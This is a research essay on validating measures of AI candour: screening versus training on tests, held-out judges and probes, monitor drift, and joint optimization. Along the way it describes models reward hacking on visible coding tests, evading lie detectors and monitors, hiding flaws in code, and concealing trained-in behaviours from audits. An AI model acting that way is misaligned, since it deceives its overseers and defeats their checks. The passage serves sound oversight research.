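The same threshold is harder to reach with a noisy method, because random error widens the spread of scores and makes a real change smaller when measured in standard deviations. If a method's reliability is r, a true change of 1 standard deviation appears as √r. By Contreras's estimates, reliability was 0.31 for human ratings of deference and 0.975 for self-reported guardedness, so a true change of 1 would appear as 0.56 in the ratings and 0.99 in the self-reports. Dividing each change by √r before applying the threshold corrects for this.

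A small test can also be too imprecise to show whether behavior changed. Suppose the behavioral measure uses 200 false claims at each checkpoint, the model corrects about 60% of them, and the standard deviation across models is 15 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for the change is then about 9.6 points, or 0.64 standard deviations. The behavioral change of 0.2 in the invented example would have a 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.84, so it would be wrong to conclude that behavior had stayed the same. Reducing the margin to 0.2 would take about 2,000 claims at each checkpoint, or fewer if both checkpoints answer the same claims and tend to fail on the same ones.

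Requiring every method to agree can cause developers to reject many real improvements. If a model has become more candid and each of four methods independently detects this 90% of the time, all four detect it only 66% of the time. If one of the methods detects the change only half the time, the figure falls to 36%, and developers reject nearly two thirds of real improvements. Requiring only three of the four to agree raises the figure in that case to 85%. But three methods can be wrong together, for example a questionnaire, a judge and a probe that researchers fitted to the judge's labels.

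A poor method can also make a model pass too easily. Shi and colleagues compared ways of scoring empathy and found that one existing warmth score matched people's judgments of which of two answers was more empathetic only 31% of the time, while six other evaluators matched them 70–80% of the time. The warmth score rose for all six fine-tuned models, including one whose scores fell on five of the other six evaluators. Developers should remove such a method before training, based on its reliability and its agreement with people, because removing it only after an unwelcome result amounts to choosing the result.

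A workable rule could have these steps:

1. Before training, choose the methods, the traits that should not change and the smallest gain worth claiming.
2. Check on a group of existing models that the methods rank candour similarly and distinguish it from the other traits.
3. Measure the original model, the trained model and the control with the same questions and the same judge.
4. Accept the claim only if candour rises by the chosen amount on a method that uses a rater and on one that does not, with no clear fall on the others.
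5. Withhold acceptance if an untrained trait rises more than half as much as candour on any method, until a further measurement explains why.
6. Call the result undecided, not negative, if the margin of error includes both no change and the chosen gain.

The fraction in step 5 is arbitrary, and developers could reasonably choose another. If the smallest gain worth claiming is 0.5 and the measurements are precise, the invented example fails step 4 and sets off the alarm in step 5. With only 200 false claims, the result on behavior would be undecided, but the example would still set off the alarm. Choosing which methods to keep out of training is a separate decision.

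### The psychiatric assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes an assessment by an outside psychiatrist who spent about 20 hours in sessions with an early version of the model. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts behind behavior, and described the model's personality as relatively healthy, with exaggerated worry and a felt compulsion to perform and earn its worth.

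The psychiatrist also wrote 400 prompts to provoke eight psychological defenses, such as denial and rationalization, along with 75 control prompts. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, judged the responses and found a defense in 2% of Mythos Preview's answers, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4, 11% for Opus 4.1 and 4% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

In *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?*, Fukui (2026) responds to the assessment as a clinical psychiatrist. Psychiatrists can compare what patients say about themselves with their history, accounts from family and colleagues, behavior in other settings and later follow-up. Fukui argues that the sessions with Mythos Preview had none of these, so the findings might describe the text that a model produces in a clinical interview, not a lasting feature of the model. Fukui also warns that if Anthropic used the defense test in training, the falling rate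 might mean that models had learned to avoid whatever the judge counts as a defense. Fukui does not claim that this happened, and calls the paper "observation, not critique".

The assessment was part of Anthropic's study of the model's possible welfare, not a test for release, and Anthropic calls it exploratory. The company used psychodynamic concepts to interpret the sessions, not as evidence that the model's underlying processes resemble a person's. It acknowledges that self-reports may reproduce training data or display emotions that training rewarded, so it also studied behavior and used probes for emotion concepts. Anthropic considers convergence among these methods "modest evidence" that they track something real, but it sets no threshold for convergence.

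Fukui's objection is strong for the interviews but weaker for the welfare study as a whole, which used several methods. Those methods mostly measured emotions and preferences between tasks, however, so they could not corroborate the compulsion to perform. Some of their agreement is also weak evidence. Anthropic reports that a judge's ratings of emotion in the model's answers correlated with probe readings, but both came from the same answers. The research group Eleos AI compared self-reports with a separate measure, the model's choices, and found that stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which tasks it chose. The model's self-reports favored creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

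Anthropic does not say that it trained on the defense test, and the psychiatrist wrote the test for this assessment, so direct training on it seems unlikely, especially for the older models. Training on other judges' scores could still have taught the models a composed tone that Sonnet 4.6 does not count as defensive. The test results also seem to conflict with the interviews. The psychiatrist named intellectualization, the use of excessive thinking to avoid uncomfortable feelings, as one of the model's main defenses, but the model showed almost no defenses on the test, which covered intellectualization. The defense may appear only in long conversations, or the judge may miss it. Clinicians could score both the session transcripts and the test answers by the same criteria, without knowing which model wrote the answers. If their ratings also fell from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, it would be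 less likely that the judge is missing defenses.

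## Testing with a measure, training on it, and holding others back

Fukui's warning about the defense test applies only if training rewarded models for doing well on it. A developer can instead use a test for screening, which means training a model without the test and discarding the model if it fails. A held-out method influences the model even less, because developers don't use its scores to train models or to choose between training runs. With four methods of measuring candour, a developer could train on one, screen with another and hold out the remaining two.

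### Screening compared with training

Screening and training both favor models that score well, but Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that they have very different results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on which checks developers should build into training, summarizes his example. A developer has many ideas for training an aligned AI (one with the goals its developers intended), but only one in ten works. The developer also has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of the others.

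If the developer trains 1,000 models from ideas picked at random, 100 are aligned and 900 are not. The test passes 90 of the aligned models and 90 of the others, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Now suppose that training rewards each model for passing. MacDermott assumes that a slight change to an unaligned model's weights would let it pass the test without becoming aligned. Training will probably make that change before it changes the model's goals. All 1,000 models then pass, but only about 100 are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, while the 10% is a judgment about what training would do.

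A test of candour might consist of 200 false claims for a model to correct. If a model has never trained on these claims and corrects most of them, it probably corrects other false claims too. But a model that trained on them could learn to correct those 200 without becoming more candid about anything else.

### Screening with several tests

MacDermott's calculation extends to several tests if one works with odds. Passing a test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by

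P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | not aligned)

which is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for his test. The odds start at 1 to 9, and one pass brings them to 1 to 1. A pass on a second, independent test of the same quality brings them to 9 to 1, or 90%.

If the tests share errors, the second one adds less evidence. Suppose it passes 90% of the aligned models that passed the first test, but also half of the unaligned models that did. Passing it then raises the odds that a model is aligned by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which brings the probability to 64%.

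| Screening | Aligned models that pass, of 100 | Unaligned models that pass, of 900 | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Models trained for each one that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% | 1 |
| One test | 90 | 90 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Two independent tests | 81 | 9 | 90% | 11.1 |
| Two tests with shared errors | 81 | 45 | 64% | 7.9 |

The overlap in the last row is realistic. If each test alone passes 10% of unaligned models, that overlap corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 between the tests' errors on those models, slightly above the average for Kohli's nine judges. With a correlation of 0.60, as for the most similar pair of judges, the 64% would fall to 58%.

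### Objections to screening

The argument works only if a reasonable share of models are aligned. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Even his better test would raise the chance from 1% to only about 8%. Two such tests would raise it to 45% if they were independent.

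Training ideas may also succeed or fail together, because the same people think of them and apply them to similar models. Suppose it is equally likely that a fifth of the ideas work and that none do, so that one in ten still works on average. If a fifth work, a model that passes has a 69% chance of being aligned. If none work, a developer who keeps training models will still find one that passes, and it will be unaligned. The overall chance is about 35%, not 50%. It falls further with each model that fails before one passes, because failures are more common when no idea works. A model that passes after ten others have failed has a 19% chance of being aligned.

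Screening also gradually turns into a search, because developers look at which models scored well, change the training accordingly and try again. They usually keep the model with the highest score instead of the first to pass. Suppose that candour and scoring error are both normally distributed across models and vary by the same amount. On average, half of the winner's lead over the other models is then error. The winner is still more candid than most, which is why selection is milder than training. But if developers keep adjusting the winning recipe to raise the score, they can end up with recipes that produce larger errors.

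MacDermott acknowledges this but says that researchers who choose between ordinary machine-learning models this way usually find it much less harmful than training on the same data. That is encouraging for a few rounds of screening, but it doesn't justify calling a test held out after a developer has consulted it before each of 50 changes.

### When a measure is better used in training

Screening leaves the supply of good models as it was, while training on a measure may improve it. For any way of training, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

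[P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | not aligned)] × (odds that a model is aligned before the test)

and training on the test can change both parts. In MacDermott's example, the test becomes useless because every model passes, and the supply stays at 10%. But suppose that training on the test raised the share of aligned models to 60%. The test would still be useless, but any model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% after screening. The developer would also need to train only one model instead of five or six, which matters when each costs a great deal. If training raised the share only to 30%, screening would be better.

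Which of these happens depends on the measure and on when developers use it. Early in training, a model may be unable to look candid without being candid, so rewarding candour then could give it lasting habits. A more capable model may have easier ways to score well than being candid. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favors training on some imperfect measures, and points out that the usual methods for making assistants helpful and honest already do this, for example by rewarding answers that a judge likes. It also holds that a measure is much more useful for evaluation if developers keep it out of training.

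Some experiments support training on a measure. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues used an accurate lie detector to decide which answers needed careful labelling. After training, the rate of undetected deception was 34% in their smallest model and 14% in their largest.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained directly on an internal measure to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They fitted probes to the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT and rewarded the model when the probes indicated that it had properly retracted or corrected a doubtful claim. On its own, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original. It made almost as many factual claims per answer (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. The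 full system, which used probes to flag doubtful claims and choose the best of 32 attempts to fix each one, reduced hallucinations by 58%.

The probes also still worked after being used as a reward. During training, they were applied to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. When Prasad and colleagues later applied them to the trained model's own activations, they worked equally well for choosing between corrections. The outside check was weaker than it could have been, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both counted the hallucinations and labelled the probes' training examples. Any mistakes it makes consistently could therefore affect both the reward and the result.

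After training on a probe with fixed weights, developers can fit a new one for evaluation. The essay on monitors cites the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who expects this to work fairly well but worries that refitting the probe every hundred steps or so during training might produce a model whose internals are hard to read with any probe.

A developer with two tests can train on one and hold the other back for evaluation. Suppose training on the first test raises the share of aligned models to 60%, and the second still fails 90% of unaligned models. A model that passes the second test then has a 93% chance of being aligned, slightly better than the 90% from screening with two independent tests. But if training on the first test means the second now fails only half of the unaligned models, the chance drops to 73%. The case for splitting the tests therefore depends on whether the held-out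 test stays accurate.

### A held-out panel with the same instructions

Keeping a judge out of training may not be enough if training used the same instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a single judge marked as met. A panel of three stronger judges from different companies applied the same rubrics but did not influence training.

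At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker of two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Results on a separate medical benchmark were consistent with the panel's judgments. The model trained with the weaker judge reached its best score partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

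So far the panel had worked as a held-out measure should. But Mahmoud and colleagues also had strong judges compare answers without a rubric. Even after training with the stronger judge, these judges preferred the original model's answers, while judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, concise and relevant.

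The panel was therefore only partly held out. It could catch the training judge's mistakes in applying the rubric, but not the rubric's omissions. A second candour judge that uses the training judge's instructions would have the same limitation.

### When scores drift and when a measure stops working

A judge and a probe have less in common than two judges using the same rubric. In July 2026, Aether Research published an experiment on whether training on one kind of measure harms the other. It used one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, and one set of programming problems. The reward depended on a visible test that a program could pass without solving the problem, so the model could earn the reward by cheating.

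Six measures gave every solution a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Four came from two judge models, the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and the stronger DeepSeek-chat. One version of each judge saw only the solution, and the other also saw the reasoning the model had written before it. The other two measures were linear probes, one trained on examples of cheating on these same problems and the other on examples of deception in other settings. In each run, the researchers subtracted a penalty based on one measure's score from the reward and tracked all six measures. Control runs had no penalty.

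The researchers distinguished between two things that can happen to a measure. Its scores may drift, so that cheating solutions look less suspicious than they used to, or it may lose its power to tell cheating from honest work. They measured this power with a statistic called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = (average score of cheating solutions − average score of honest solutions) / s

where s is the typical standard deviation of the scores within each group. A d′ of 0 means that the measure cannot distinguish the groups at all. If the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution, the probability that a randomly drawn cheating solution scores higher than a randomly drawn honest one is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

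Invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose s is 0.1, and before training a developer flags every solution that scores above 0.55.

| | Cheating, average | Honest, average | d′ | Errors with the old threshold | Errors with the best new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3 | 7% of cheating missed, 7% of honest work flagged | the same |
| After drift | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3 | 93% of cheating missed, almost no honest work flagged | 7% and 7%, at 0.25 |
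| After loss of power | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 7% of cheating missed, 69% of honest work flagged | 31% and 31%, at 0.65 |

After drift alone, the old threshold misses nearly all of the cheating, but choosing a new one, called recalibration, makes the measure as good as before. After a loss of power, no threshold works well. The average score for cheating falls a lot after drift but doesn't change after a loss of power, so a developer who watched only that average would miss the problem that recalibration can't fix.

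### Which measures failed together

Most of the measures lost a little power even in the control runs, probably because the model cheated more as training went on. The researchers subtracted this loss before comparing the other runs. Their main results for d′ were:

- Training on the weaker judge seemed to reduce the power of the probes.
- Training on a probe clearly reduced the power of both judges, perhaps by more than it reduced the power of the other probe.
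- Training on the stronger judge seemed to make most of the other measures better at telling cheating from honest work.

Drift followed a somewhat different pattern. When training lowered the scores one version of the weaker judge gave to cheating, the other version's scores fell too. Training on judges also lowered the probes' scores slightly, while training on probes lowered the judges' scores less often. The stronger judge's scores barely changed. When they did fall, the weaker judge's scores fell at least as much, but this estimate is based on small drops, often from 1.0 to 0.9.

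Overall, the held-out measures were more likely to share the training measure's drift than its loss of power, so recalibration could make many of them usable again. Recalibration requires an anchor that can sort a new sample of the trained model's work into good and bad, which is harder to find for candour than for programming.

In one run, recalibration would not have been enough. The researchers trained on the version of the weaker judge that was given the model's reasoning. For the corresponding version of the stronger judge, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and the probability that it scored a cheating solution above an honest one fell from 99.6% to 81%. If the scores were normally distributed, the best possible threshold would have misclassified about 3% of solutions before training and 27% afterwards. The stronger judge still gave cheating solutions high suspicion scores, but it now scored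 honest solutions much higher than before. For both versions of the weaker judge and both probes, d′ fell to about 0. The weaker judge rated almost all cheating as innocent, while the probes gave high scores to all solutions.

The probes' failure is especially relevant to internal measures of candour. As in the study by Prasad and colleagues, the probes read the original model's activations, but here that model was processing the trained model's text. The probes and the model they read were the same before and after training, so only the text can explain the loss of accuracy. A developer who tested such a probe on an old set of labelled texts would find it as accurate as ever. To learn whether it works on what the trained model now writes, the developer would have to test it on new answers.

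These results are preliminary. They come from a few dozen runs, and the comparisons of power leave out runs in which the model never cheated more than 10% of the time. Many of the margins of error are wide, and the researchers advise against relying on the figure for any particular pair. Cheating on a programming problem is also much easier to define than a lack of candour.

Still, a few dozen runs are enough to show that measures of different kinds can fail together. The researchers said they could not have predicted whether training on judges would help or harm the probes. They think it will often be safe to train on judges and evaluate with probes, or the reverse, but that a developer should have some evidence that it is safe in the particular case. They also found that power tended to decline gradually. Checking a held-out measure several times during training would therefore give more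 warning than checking it once at the end, but a developer who acts on every check is using the measure to search for a model that passes.

### Training on one method and testing the rest

A reader of the essay on monitors proposed a general form of this experiment. Researchers would train a model on one of N methods of detecting some unwanted behavior, then measure how much less often the model shows the behavior and how much worse the other methods have become at detecting it when it occurs. Both measurements are necessary. If training on a judge made a model candid, the other measures of sycophancy would fall because there was less sycophancy to find, even if they were as accurate as before.

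The proposal names a suitable set of models, from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to produce 56 models with hidden behaviors, four for each of 14 behaviors, including flattery and sycophantic deference. Because they trained the behaviors in, they know which one each model has.

Building the set already involved training on one method, self-report. After giving the models their behaviors, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to them. Before this step, models admitted their behavior in answer to about 9% or 51% of direct questions, depending on how they had acquired it. The more effective of two ways of discouraging admissions lowered these figures to about 1% and 2%. A judge's ratings still put every model's behavior well above the original Llama's level.

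Other methods also seem to have become less effective. The researchers had an AI agent investigate each model with various tools, including some that read activations. Models trained by the method that reduced admissions most were substantially harder to investigate, whatever the behavior or kind of tool. But the published comparison covers only two ways of discouraging admissions and leaves out models without such training, so it can't show how much less effective each tool became.

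Some experiments on personality traits resemble the proposal but take a different approach. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questionnaire items about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). Training on as few as 36 items changed the models' answers to other questionnaires and their choices in moral dilemmas and tests of deception. The changes resembled differences the researchers had found among 318 people.

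In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on less direct material, namely short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or capable. They then gave the models a questionnaire that also covered things absent from training, such as how a person copes and what they remember. On those parts, the models chose the answer that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

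The training also changed behavior. On factual questions they could answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. Wu and colleagues predicted this before testing, and it held in all five sets of models. Fine-tuning can thus affect more than steering with descriptions of a trait, which changed self-report but not behavior in the risk-taking study by Kocielnik and colleagues.

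These results complicate the use of held-out methods in another way. If training on self-descriptions raises a behavioral measure of candour, the measure may still be sound and the model may really have changed. Lulla and colleagues and Wu and colleagues showed that a trait spreads from the training material to other measures. They did not check, or set out to check, whether those measures could still distinguish a model with the trait from one without it.

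No one appears to have published the full experiment for a trait. For candour, researchers would use each of the four methods as the reward in a separate training run, add a control run, and check each trained model with the three methods held out, which gives 12 pairs of reward and held-out method. To test judge ratings, internal measures and counts of corrections, people could sort the trained models' new answers into candid and sycophantic ones, and researchers could compare each method's d′ before and after training. Self-report needs a different design because a questionnaire gives one score for a whole model rather than one for each answer. Researchers can test how well it distinguishes candid models from sycophantic ones only on a group of models whose candour is already known. AuditBench has eight models with flattery or sycophantic deference, so researchers would have to build more,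 including candid ones, and put every model in the group through the same further training.

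## Whether optimizing every method at once defeats the check

A method that developers hold out of training cannot improve the model. With four measures of candour, they might prefer to reward all four at once, in the hope that no shortcut will satisfy a questionnaire, a judge, a count of corrections and a probe together. The main argument against this plan has four premises:

1. Agreement between methods is evidence of a trait only if the methods would probably have disagreed had the trait been absent.
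2. Optimizing all the methods together favors models that score highly on every one of them.
3. Some models without the trait would also score highly on every method.
4. Training can reach such models.

If all four hold, agreement after joint optimization shows little about whether the model has the trait.

### What agreement is worth after training

As with screening tests, high scores on all four methods are evidence that a model is candid only if candid models get them more often than other models do. Suppose that, before any optimization, 80% of candid models and 2% of the others score highly on all four. Such scores then multiply the odds that a model is candid by 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. If optimizing all four methods at once raises the two figures to 95% and 60%, the same scores multiply the odds by only about 1.6.

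If the factor is close to 1, the developer can learn little from the four scores about whether the model is candid, because they would look much the same either way. Joint optimization may still have made nearly every model candid, in which case a developer who trusts the result would be right. But the grounds for that trust would have to come from elsewhere, for example from checks of earlier models trained by the same procedure.

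Whether joint optimization favors agreement among the methods depends on how developers combine the scores. Suppose one model scores 9, 9, 9 and 1 on the four methods and another scores 6 on each. The first model ranks higher if developers use the average score (7 against 6), but the second ranks higher if they use the lowest score (6 against 1). When training rewards the average, a single bad score can remain and serve as a warning. Rewarding the lowest score, or the product of the scores, tends to remove such warnings because a model gains most by raising its worst result.

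A model could pass every test without having the trait. In small models, combined steering directions have already moved self-report and risk-taking together, although nearly separate directions controlled the two. But a trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way, so a model that corrected its users in every situation would be candid. To pass all four methods without being candid, a model has to behave differently in situations that nobody tested, and a wider range of tests leaves fewer of those. It is harder to say whether optimization would produce such a model.

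### How much a search can overstate quality

Picking the best of several candidates is the simplest form of joint optimization, and Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how misleading it can be. Suppose a developer scores K candidates, which may be answers or whole models, by several methods and keeps the one with the highest average score. The winner's score overstates its quality by its average error across the methods, which cannot exceed the largest average error among the K candidates. The variance of a candidate's average error depends on how much the methods' errors overlap.

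The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. It uses the fact that the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all K exponentials. For any positive number λ, this leads to

E[largest z] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

where log is the natural logarithm. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), so

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

If the methods overrate every candidate by the same amount, that constant comes on top, but it has no effect on which candidate wins.

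The table gives the bound for methods whose errors each have a variance of 1. The last two columns show what to expect if true quality also has a variance of 1, and both quality and errors are normally distributed and independent across candidates.

| Methods | v | Bound, K = 100 | Bound, K = 10,000 | Expected overstatement, K = 100 | Winner's true lead over the average, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
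| One | 1 | 3.03 | 4.29 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Four, error correlation 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.40 | 3.39 | 1.23 | 1.97 |
| Infinitely many, error correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.15 | 3.03 | 1.02 | 2.05 |
| Four, uncorrelated errors | 0.25 | 1.52 | 2.15 | 0.56 | 2.24 |

Four methods with uncorrelated errors beat any number of methods whose errors correlate at 0.5. Searching a hundred times as many candidates raises the bound by only about 40%. The search inflates the winner's score, but the score is still useful. With four overlapping methods, the winner's true quality is 1.97 standard deviations above the average candidate's, compared with 2.51 if the developer could observe quality directly.

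However, agreement among the methods does not reveal the inflation. If the methods are equally noisy and their errors are equally correlated, the spread of their scores around the average is unrelated to the average itself. The four methods therefore disagree about the winner as much as about any other candidate, no matter how much error they share.

### Tests on real judges

Afrin and Shihab also measured the effect with reward models, which are trained to score answers. Two small language models each wrote up to 32 answers per prompt, and a reward model that was in none of the panels served as a proxy for true quality. Four judges from three model families were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. Compared with a single judge, the panel of four lowered the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one writer and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by not picking the best available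 answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The test used only one panel of four, so part of the improvement may come from the particular judges in it.

A second test avoided that problem by forming every possible panel from five judges. It used mathematics problems with known answers. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the quality of its chosen answer by less. All the success rates were low because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time. Averaging the five judges' scores led to a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and no alternative, such as using the lowest score or giving less weight to judges with overlapping errors, did clearly better.

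The researchers also tried to turn measured errors into a guaranteed limit for a real task. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was never tighter than the range of the scores, and they estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs. Getting such a limit for candour would require people to rate most of those answers.

### Why training can do more damage than a search

The bound covers candidates drawn from a fixed source. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that react to earlier scores, provided that the errors stay just as small no matter what the search has already found. They exclude training in which the model keeps changing, because that condition can fail there.

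Suppose all four methods greatly overrate one answer in a million. A search over 100 answers has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such an answer. Training produces far more answers, and once an overrated one appears, its high score makes similar answers more likely in the next round. If their odds doubled each round, they would make up about half of all answers after 20 rounds.

Wahi describes the same contrast in terms of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Keeping the best of n answers moves a model's output by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for 100 answers. Changing the weights has no such built-in limit. In training, unlike in a search, developers can also pass the signal through an internal measure, so that each step adjusts the activations behind the score as well as the choice of words.

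Optimization with greater reach does not always produce a worse result. In a worked example with five possible outputs, Wahi used a flexible form of optimization as a stand-in for training and compared it with picking the best of up to 4,096 samples. True quality started at 0.31. It peaked at 0.67 and ended at 0.40 under flexible optimization, while under selection it peaked at 0.68 and ended at 0.10. The outcome depended on where the score was wrong and how far each method optimized.

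Experiments that train on several judges at once give some support to the fourth premise. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023) found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Groups worked better when their members' training differed from the earliest stage rather than only in the last. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a model on the average verdict of four evaluator models. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell, while the average verdict kept improving.

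More judges of the same kind would not have solved this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as a group of reward models grows, the trained model approaches the one that best fits their average scores, including any bias they share. Wahi similarly argues that even a varied panel of judges may not make independent errors, since all its members may like long answers or familiar phrases, and that repeated optimization against one panel can expose their shared blind spots. Wahi therefore recommends judging a panel by the quality of the resulting work and by whether a trick that fools one member fools the rest, rather than by how well the members agree. The five-judge vote that made models lose most of their former capitals illustrates the problem.

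### When having the trait is the easiest way to pass

All of those panels consisted of language models reading the same answers. A questionnaire, a judge, a count of corrections and a probe have less in common. The best reply to the argument is that, because of these differences, training usually wouldn't produce a model that passes every method without having the trait, though such a model could exist.

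Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that training generally finds the solution that is easiest to learn. A measure therefore has to be extremely robust if defeating it is the only way for a model to do well, but if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the measure only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behavior is to learn.

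An invented example shows why variety among the methods matters. Suppose that becoming candid requires 10 units of change to a model's weights, that a shortcut past any one method requires 4, and that training finds the smallest change that satisfies every method. Training on one method then produces a shortcut. Training on two produces two shortcuts, which require 8 units, still less than candour. With four methods, the shortcuts would require 16 units, so training produces candour instead. But if one shortcut works on the questionnaire, the judge and the probe alike, the model needs only two shortcuts to pass all four methods. These require 8 units, so training produces shortcuts again. This reply, like the rest of the case for using several methods, therefore depends on how far their errors overlap.

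Whether joint optimization defeats the check also depends on what else developers reward. If users prefer flattery and the reward includes their approval, candour lowers the model's reward at every step. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that the reasoning a model writes before it answers became less useful for monitoring when rewards for the reasoning conflicted with rewards for the answers. They also predicted that unrelated rewards would do no harm and that rewards favouring the same behaviour would help. By analogy, joint optimization should work better for candour if developers first remove the rewards that conflict with it.

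The essay cites an Anthropic experiment as evidence for varied methods. Researchers rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for hiding flaws in code from monitors. One monitor saw the finished code, and another also saw the model's reasoning. Reasoning helped the model succeed against either monitor alone but not against both together. The essay cautiously concludes that several strong and varied monitors may be hard to satisfy dishonestly. Both monitors were language models, so the experiment is weaker evidence about combinations such as a judge and a questionnaire.

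### Evidence from rewards based on internal measures

Internal measures differ most from the other methods, and researchers have now trained models on them in several settings. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when such training produces honest models. They built about 65,000 examples in which an assistant could answer a question truthfully or contradict the information it had. They fitted a probe to 5% of the examples and used it as a lie detector on the rest. They gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, to imitate raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it.

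If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen at random earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average. This is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. Lying could therefore pay under a moderately good detector only if a model learned to favor the lies that it missed. Whether models learned this depended on three conditions:

- **Accuracy of the detector.** In reinforcement learning with GRPO, a detector that caught 95% of lies led to a model that lied in 8% of its answers. With one that caught 57%, the figure was 93%.
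- **Distance from an honest starting point.** The researchers subtracted a penalty, proportional to the KL divergence, for moving away from a reference model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. When it caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.
- **Room to explore.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of answer pairs instead of answers that the model writes during training. It kept deception below 25% for detectors of realistic accuracy.

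Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, limited exploration, a strong penalty and another monitor that isn't used in training. Their models had already learned to be honest before the experiment, which probably made it easier for them to stay honest. They also doubt that developers of the largest models would accept such a strong penalty. The three conditions fit the reply about the easiest path, since each one makes honesty easier or makes deception harder for training to find.

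Prasad and colleagues came closer to optimizing several measures together when they trained Gemma to correct its own false statements. They multiplied the probe's score by the original model's ratings for legibility and staying on topic, so a poor result on any of the three lowered the reward. The reward probes, which read a frozen copy of the original model, still ranked corrections well after training. Prasad and colleagues conclude that making good corrections was easier for the model to learn than evading the probes.

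Another set of probes in the same system flagged doubtful claims but was never used as a reward. On the trained model's text, 85–88% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and they found 56–61% of all false claims. The researchers don't give the same figures for the original model, so it is unclear how much of the probes' error came from training. The researchers trained for only 360 steps and say that the protection might not last through further optimization.

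The newest tests, also from Goodfire, are in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). One measured sycophancy by how often a model abandoned a factual answer when a user objected. Preference training normally made the open model OLMo 3 7B more sycophantic. The researchers added a penalty on how strongly the model's preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction. This kept sycophancy near its earlier level, while the model kept nearly all the other benefits of the training. The original direction still ranked a sycophantic reply above another reply 93% of the time, compared with 98% before, and a newly fitted probe made no errors.

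In a second test, a model solved number puzzles and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the cheating rate from about 15% to 100%. With a penalty based on an internal measure, cheating almost disappeared and the model honestly solved 96–98% of the puzzles. This result didn't depend on a judge's opinion, because file openings are recorded.

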